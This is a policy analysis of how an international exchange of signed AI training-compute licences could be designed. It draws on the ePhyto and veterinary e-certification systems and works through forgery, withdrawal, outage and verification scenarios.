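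STDF's *Summary Report of the Third Virtual Meeting* (2020) records that in December 2020 the IPPC Secretariat raised the possibility of expanding the Hub to cover all plant, animal and food safety certificates. The system then had enough money for about two and a half years, and covering more kinds of certificate could have brought in more organisations to share the cost.

The organisations that would have had to join were reluctant. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) and Codex Alimentarius, which sets international food standards, both told Pogorelsky that they would not act unless their members pressed them to. In *Electronic sanitary certificates for safe international trade in animals and animal products*, WOAH ruled out building or running a platform and limited itself to setting standards. It published its guidance on data formats for electronic veterinary certificates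 (WOAH, 2024) ten years after the IPPC adopted its electronic appendix. Pogorelsky suggests that progress was slow partly because veterinary authorities may not have easier trade as an official goal, as many plant health agencies do.

The push came from Latin America and the Caribbean. In 2023 the Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture (IICA) and the STDF surveyed 32 countries in the Americas. Twenty of them issued no electronic veterinary certificates, and ten of the other twelve exchanged them only bilaterally. Thirty of the 32 were willing to consider a shared protocol. These figures come from IICA's *Enhancing multilateral e-veterinary certification in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024), the application for a project of about USD 1.05 million to build such a protocol.

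The project began in May 2024. Eighteen months later its technical committee was still preparing to compare data formats and pick pilot countries, according to STDF's *Summary Report of the 12th Virtual Meeting* (2025). Software development started in February 2026, according to WOAH's *Digital platforms can transform animal health*, and a prototype was ready by May. STDF's *Summary Report of the 13th Virtual Meeting* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first pilots. UNICC, which developed the ePhyto Hub, is building the platform. But the IPPC reports that the project is developing its own approach and that the IPPC Secretariat is only following its progress.

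### Why the certificate had to come first

A relay can deliver any file, but the receiving software has to know what each field means. Plant health officials had agreed on most of these definitions before UNICC wrote any code. They needed only two model certificates, one for export and one for re-export. By contrast, Brazil alone had more than 600 veterinary certificates for different products and trading partners, according to STDF and IICA's *Electronic SPS Certification in the Americas* (2023), a report on a workshop in Costa Rica. Without a common model, each pair of countries has to negotiate its own. Some workshop participants wanted to limit the form to the fields that trade needs and attach everything else. The Latin American project has taken a similar approach and will start with a few products.

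Chile's delegates disagreed with all this preparation. They thought earlier talks had spent too long on approval and that countries with data to send should simply begin. Chile has since done so. 3tres3's *Mexico and Chile implement electronic certification for trade in pork* (April 2026) reported that the two countries' health authorities now send each other meat certificates directly as XML. Mexico and Uruguay also exchange veterinary certificates without paper. Two willing countries do not have to wait for a regional standard, but they still have to agree on the certificate, and do so again with each new partner.

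AI licensing has no old licences to reconcile, but it will lose this advantage if several countries write their own licensing laws first. Authorities could interpret even a simple field, such as the compute limit, differently. One might count only the main training run, while another includes failed attempts and later training. They would also have to agree on how to count operations on shorter numbers, since many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Otherwise, a licence for 5 × 10²⁷ operations could allow one developer twice as much training as another. A technical committee could settle these definitions in a few months, and this would be much easier before any country has issued a licence.

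### What the licence would contain

No published design appears to exist for exchanging AI training licences between countries. The design below is therefore an analysis that combines parts of the two trade systems with proposals for AI chips and cloud companies.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a signed, machine-readable certificate for AI systems in high-risk uses, which is the closest existing model for the licence record itself. The certificate records what the system may do, the conditions, the version of the rules that the authority applied, the expiry date and whether the authority has revoked it. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the audit file, so that nobody can later replace the file. Hospitals, ports and insurers could query the certificate. The proposal covers the use of finished systems, but most of the certificate's fields would also suit a training licence.

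| Field | Example | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence number | A long random number | B's regulator, the cloud operator |
| Issuer | Licensing authority of state A | B's regulator, the cloud operator |
| Holder | Developer's legal name and company number | B's regulator, the cloud operator |
| Compute limit | 5 × 10²⁷ operations | B's regulator for all sites in B; each cloud operator for its own share |
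| Sites | One data centre in state B | B's regulator for all sites in B; each cloud operator for its own |
| Dates | Earliest start, latest finish | B's regulator, the cloud operator |
| Conditions | Weekly usage reports | Whoever has to carry them out or check them |
| Status | Valid, suspended, withdrawn or completed | B's regulator, the cloud operator |
| Fingerprint of the application | A short string of characters | B's regulator |

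The issuing authority would keep the full record and sign a separate extract for each recipient. A cloud operator that also builds AI models would then learn which customer it may serve and how much computing it may supply, but nothing about the training method or a rival's other data centres.

The compute limit must be divided among the sites, because two operators who each saw the full limit could together supply twice the permitted amount. If the developer wants to move work from one data centre to another, the issuer reduces the first site's share and increases the second's. These shares take the place of the "used" mark on a CITES permit.

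### The parts of the exchange

Checkers would first need a list of recognised issuers and their public keys. The IPPC registers countries through their official contact points, which is a good start. But anyone who can change a key on the list can also forge licences, so the body that carries the messages should not be the only one to keep the list. Five or ten regulators could exchange keys at a meeting and confirm any later change by telephone.

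An AI exchange would require the issuer to sign every licence, whereas signatures are optional on the ePhyto Hub. The host could then delay or lose a licence but could not forge one. If the issuer also encrypts the extract for B's regulator, the host cannot read it.

The host would still see that A had sent something to B, which is revealing when there are only a few licences. The authorities could hide this by sending each other a message of fixed length every hour, whether or not they have anything to report. Most would contain random characters. Five states would send 5 × 4 × 24 = 480 messages a day, a trivial number.

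The relay would deliver the licence, and a status service alongside it would report whether the licence is still valid. Each issuer would keep its own register and sign every answer and its timestamp. An answer would remain valid for 72 hours, and regulators would check once a day. To hide which licences they are watching, regulators could send every issuer the same number of queries each day.

Companies would reach the exchange only through their national authority. There is a small precedent in the plant health system. In late 2023 and early 2024, the ePhyto Steering Group discussed how private trade platforms could obtain certificates. According to the minutes in IPPC (2024), a platform can retrieve a certificate only if the exporter chooses this and the exporting authority agrees. Similarly, an AI developer could name its cloud operator in the application and consent to the operator receiving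 an extract.

The law must also require the operator to wait for the licence check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring cloud companies to identify customers who exceed a compute threshold, log their use and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone without approval. Regulators would inspect the logs. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) considers extending such duties to technology companies that use their own machines. The regulator would have to do the checking itself in those cases.

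The exchange also needs a host that the participants accept as neutral. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national approval of large training runs. Such an agency could own the licence format, while a technical body such as UNICC ran the computers. The IPPC divides the work similarly. If signatures and encryption are compulsory, participants need to trust the host less than they need to trust UNICC now, so rival states might find it easier to agree on a host.

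The existing Hub would be a poor choice, even though it could carry the messages. It has no status service and would not hide who had sent what to whom. The plant health officials who supervise it also have no reason to take responsibility for AI.

### A run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations

Suppose a developer in state A wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations on rented computers in state B. One million H100 chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 116 days. At USD 2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about USD 5.6 billion. A developer using newer chips would need fewer of them.

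The developer applies to A's licensing authority and names the data centre in B. The authority approves the run, signs the extracts and sends them to B's regulator through the relay. B's regulator verifies the signature with the key it holds for A and queries the status service. Because so much depends on this one licence, an official also telephones A's authority. The regulator then checks that the run complies with B's own law and sends the cloud operator its extract.

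The operator confirms that its customer holds the licence, then starts the machines. Each week it tells B's regulator how many chip-hours it has supplied. The regulator forwards the total to A, the issuer, which subtracts it from the limit. When the run ends, A marks the licence as completed and cancels any unused chip-hours so that the developer cannot use them for something else.

### A forged licence

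A developer without a licence could send the cloud operator a convincing forgery in the name of A's authority. The operator would forward it to B's regulator, which would find that it had received no such licence from A and that the signature did not match A's public key. The operator would then have to turn the developer away. An intruder who took over the host's computers could send the forgery to B through the proper channel, but still could not sign it as A.

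Someone who stole country A's signing key could forge a licence that passed the signature test. A's register would have no record of the licence, so a status query or telephone call would expose it. But an official in A who controlled both the key and the register could add a false record, and the status query would then show the licence as valid. For a licence this valuable, A should require two officials to sign, each with a separate key.

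Some proposals go further and require several governments to sign. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that AI chips could block certain training runs unless all or most of a group of governments had approved them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes similar schemes, in which training starts only once every required party has signed. Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen key and against a government that favours its own developer. But if every signature is necessary, each government can veto the others' training runs. Requiring the signatures of A and B would be a reasonable compromise for a run that takes place in B, since B's regulator has to approve it anyway.

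A fraudster could also present a genuine licence that belongs to somebody else. The exchange cannot detect this alone, so the operator has to verify its customer's identity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that cloud companies already collect a wide range of customer information, and that customers have little ability to alter billing records. A front company with convincing papers might still pass this check. B's regulator can make this harder by asking the licence holder, through A, to confirm the order.

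### Withdrawal in week six

At the end of the sixth week, the developer has used about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations, or 36% of the limit. A's authority withdraws the licence, perhaps because evaluators found something alarming in a test of the unfinished model. It changes the status in its register and sends a signed withdrawal through the relay. With hourly messages, B's regulator should receive the withdrawal within about an hour and can order the operator to stop.

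If the host loses the message or holds it back, the next daily query shows the new status. If somebody also blocks the queries, B's last valid answer expires within 72 hours, and the operator must stop the run unless it gets a new one. In the worst case, the run continues for three days after the withdrawal and uses another 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 2.6% of the limit. The ePhyto Hub has no such safeguard.

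Chips could enforce the same rule without relying on the cloud operator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a component that holds a signed authorisation, which a regulator has to renew periodically. If the authorisation expires, the chip slows down or stops. A could then decline to renew the authorisation instead of sending a withdrawal. Such components are not yet secure enough against a determined state, so for now the cloud operator would have to switch off the machines.

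Stopping the machines does not remove the partly trained model. The developer could copy the saved files to a third country and resume training there, perhaps after a delay of only a few weeks. A withdrawal therefore has to state what happens to the saved files, and B's law has to let the regulator freeze them.

B also has to decide in advance whether a foreign withdrawal binds it. A might withdraw a licence for political reasons, and B's regulator could not tell this from the message. Stopping the training first and asking for reasons afterwards would be safer, but idle chips cost about USD 48 million a day in rent. That cost also makes a false withdrawal an attractive form of sabotage, so any withdrawal should need two signatures and a telephone call, as the licence does.

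### A 33-hour outage

The ePhyto system failed for 33 hours in January 2026, which is a realistic length for an outage. If only the relay fails for that long, the run in B is unaffected because the licence has already arrived. New licences have to wait, which is inconvenient but acceptable before a four-month run.

A failure of the status service is harder to handle, because B's regulator can no longer confirm that the licence is valid. The regulator could order the operator to stop at once or let the run continue for a grace period.

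| | Stop at once | 72-hour grace period |
|---|---|---|
| Idle rent during a 33-hour outage | About USD 66 million | None |
| Extra operations if A withdraws the licence as the outage begins | None | Up to 5.9 × 10²⁵, or 1.2% of the limit |
| Extra operations if the outage goes on | None | At most 1.3 × 10²⁶, or 2.6% of the limit |
| What an attacker gains by causing an outage | Halts every licensed run that relies on the service | Hides a withdrawal for up to three days |

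The grace period is better for a run already under way. It starts with the last signed answer, and regulators query once a day, so at least 48 hours should remain when an outage begins, enough to cover an outage of 33 hours. If a rule stopped every run at once, an expired network certificate would cost tens of millions of dollars, and governments would soon come under pressure to abandon the rule.

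The grace period is too long in two situations. Near the end of a run, three more days might be enough to finish the model. B's regulator should therefore require confirmation by telephone before the developer may take the finished model out of the data centre. An urgent safety withdrawal also should not have to wait for the computers to recover, so A's officials need a telephone number in B that somebody answers at night.

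No new run should start during an outage. The developer has usually spent months preparing and can wait another day or two.

When the grace period ends, B's regulator can telephone A each day and record the answer. This would also help countries whose connection stays broken for weeks, as happened to some users of the ePhyto Hub. If chips enforced the licences themselves, the grace period would have to be in their settings from the start, because a telephone call cannot restart a chip whose authorisation has expired.

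### A state that is not connected

If B has not joined the exchange, A can still give the developer a signed licence to take to the cloud operator, who can check the signature using the public key on the website of A's authority. A signed file needs no relay, and one with a short validity period would not need a status service either. But the operator does not have to ask for a licence, so a developer who expects A to refuse one can rent the same machines without mentioning it.

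A has some power over its own developers. It can license only runs at sites in connected states and penalise a company that trains elsewhere. If it controls the supply of advanced chips, it could also make joining the exchange a condition for buying them. These measures would not apply to a run that never crosses a border.

Connected states should also avoid accepting weaker proof from states outside the exchange. Importing countries do this when they accept paper certificates, and fresh fruit might rot if they didn't, but a training run can be delayed without spoiling. A regulator can therefore refuse any foreign licence that has no valid signature or that it cannot confirm with the issuer, even if the developer has to wait.

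### How much traffic there would be

If 200 licences were in force all year, each covering five cloud operators, and each licence were checked daily for every operator, the exchange would handle 200 × 5 × 365 = 365,000 queries a year. According to IPPC (2026), the ePhyto Hub carries an average of 300,000 certificates a month, or 3.6 million a year, so the AI exchange would have about a tenth of its traffic. The share would be about 16% using the lower figure of 2.35 million certificates from the IPPC's country table.

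Both shares are small, and the estimate of 365,000 queries is probably too high. If each run lasted 116 days, there would be 116,000 queries, and regulators could reduce the number further by checking once for all the operators in their country. A very low compute threshold could bring thousands of licences, but even this would not strain the technology. The estimate comes to 1,000 queries a day, or 24,000 with hourly checks, and the Hub could already handle 100,000 certificates a day in 2020.

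### Hub, direct links or a telephone call

With so little traffic, a small group of states probably doesn't need a hub. At the IPPC's 2016 prices, the ten direct links between five states would cost USD 500,000 and a hub would cost USD 350,000. An exchange for AI licences would need stronger security and would probably cost more, but the expense would hardly matter. The developer in the example pays USD 2 million an hour in rent, so at the IPPC's prices a hub would cost about as much as ten minutes of the run, and direct links about fifteen.

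The experience of veterinary authorities gives some support for direct links between countries. Mexico has working links with Chile and Uruguay, while the regional system is still a prototype. The slow Swiss–French link under CITES is evidence against direct links, but much of the difficulty there came from the export stamp and the "used" mark, which an AI exchange could avoid.

Manual confirmation might be enough at first. Two hundred licences with five operators each would require 1,000 first checks a year. If each check is a call that takes two officials half an hour, the total is 1,000 working hours, or a little over half a year's work for one person. Thirty licences with one foreign operator each would require 30 calls. If the issuer promises to call as soon as it withdraws a licence, officials would not need to make tedious daily checks by telephone.

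Telephone calls can be faked, because software can now imitate a person's voice. The officials should call back on a number they exchanged in advance and compare a code that they never send by email. They should also keep the signed licence file as proof of what the issuer approved, in case of a dispute. A promise to call if something goes wrong is weaker than a status answer that expires, because silence could mean that all is well or that somebody forgot to call.

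Five states that trust one another could therefore begin with signed files, telephone calls and a shared list of keys, and add direct status queries once they have found that the licence format works. A hub becomes more useful as the group grows, because twenty states would need 190 links if they all exchanged licences directly. Even a small group may find a hub useful if two important states refuse to connect their systems directly but would both accept a neutral host.

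If the licence is a signed file in an agreed format, states can send it through any of four arrangements and change from one to another later. These are links between pairs of governments, regional hubs, federations of equal systems, and signed credentials that can be checked without a central exchange. UN/CEFACT is revising its advice on connecting national trade systems and expects to finish in August or September 2027. STDF reports that the new version will cover all four arrangements.

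### What is running on the chips

The exchange can show B's regulator that A's authority issued the licence, that nobody has altered it and that it was valid at the last check, but not that the job on the machines is the one the licence describes. A developer could use the licensed chips to train a different model or ignore a condition about the data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which an inspector compares the computing that a data centre could have supplied with the computing that its owner has accounted for. If a site's 1.2 million chips all worked without a break for a week, as its owner claims, they supplied 201.6 million chip-hours. If the owner's records account for only 150 million of these, the inspector knows that the other 51.6 million went into something undeclared. The method requires records of what each job did and a reliable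 count of the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the cable between the data centre and the outside world. An inspector's device would record a digital fingerprint and the time of everything that goes in or out. The owner must later show that the declared jobs match this traffic. The inspector does not need to trust the owner's chips, but somebody has to install and guard the device. The matching is also difficult because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, software cannot assume that whatever enters during a training run is training data and whatever leaves is the trained model.

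B's regulator could send the results of such checks to A through the exchange, in the same message as the weekly usage report. A would then have to rely on B's inspectors, just as B relies on A's licensing authority.
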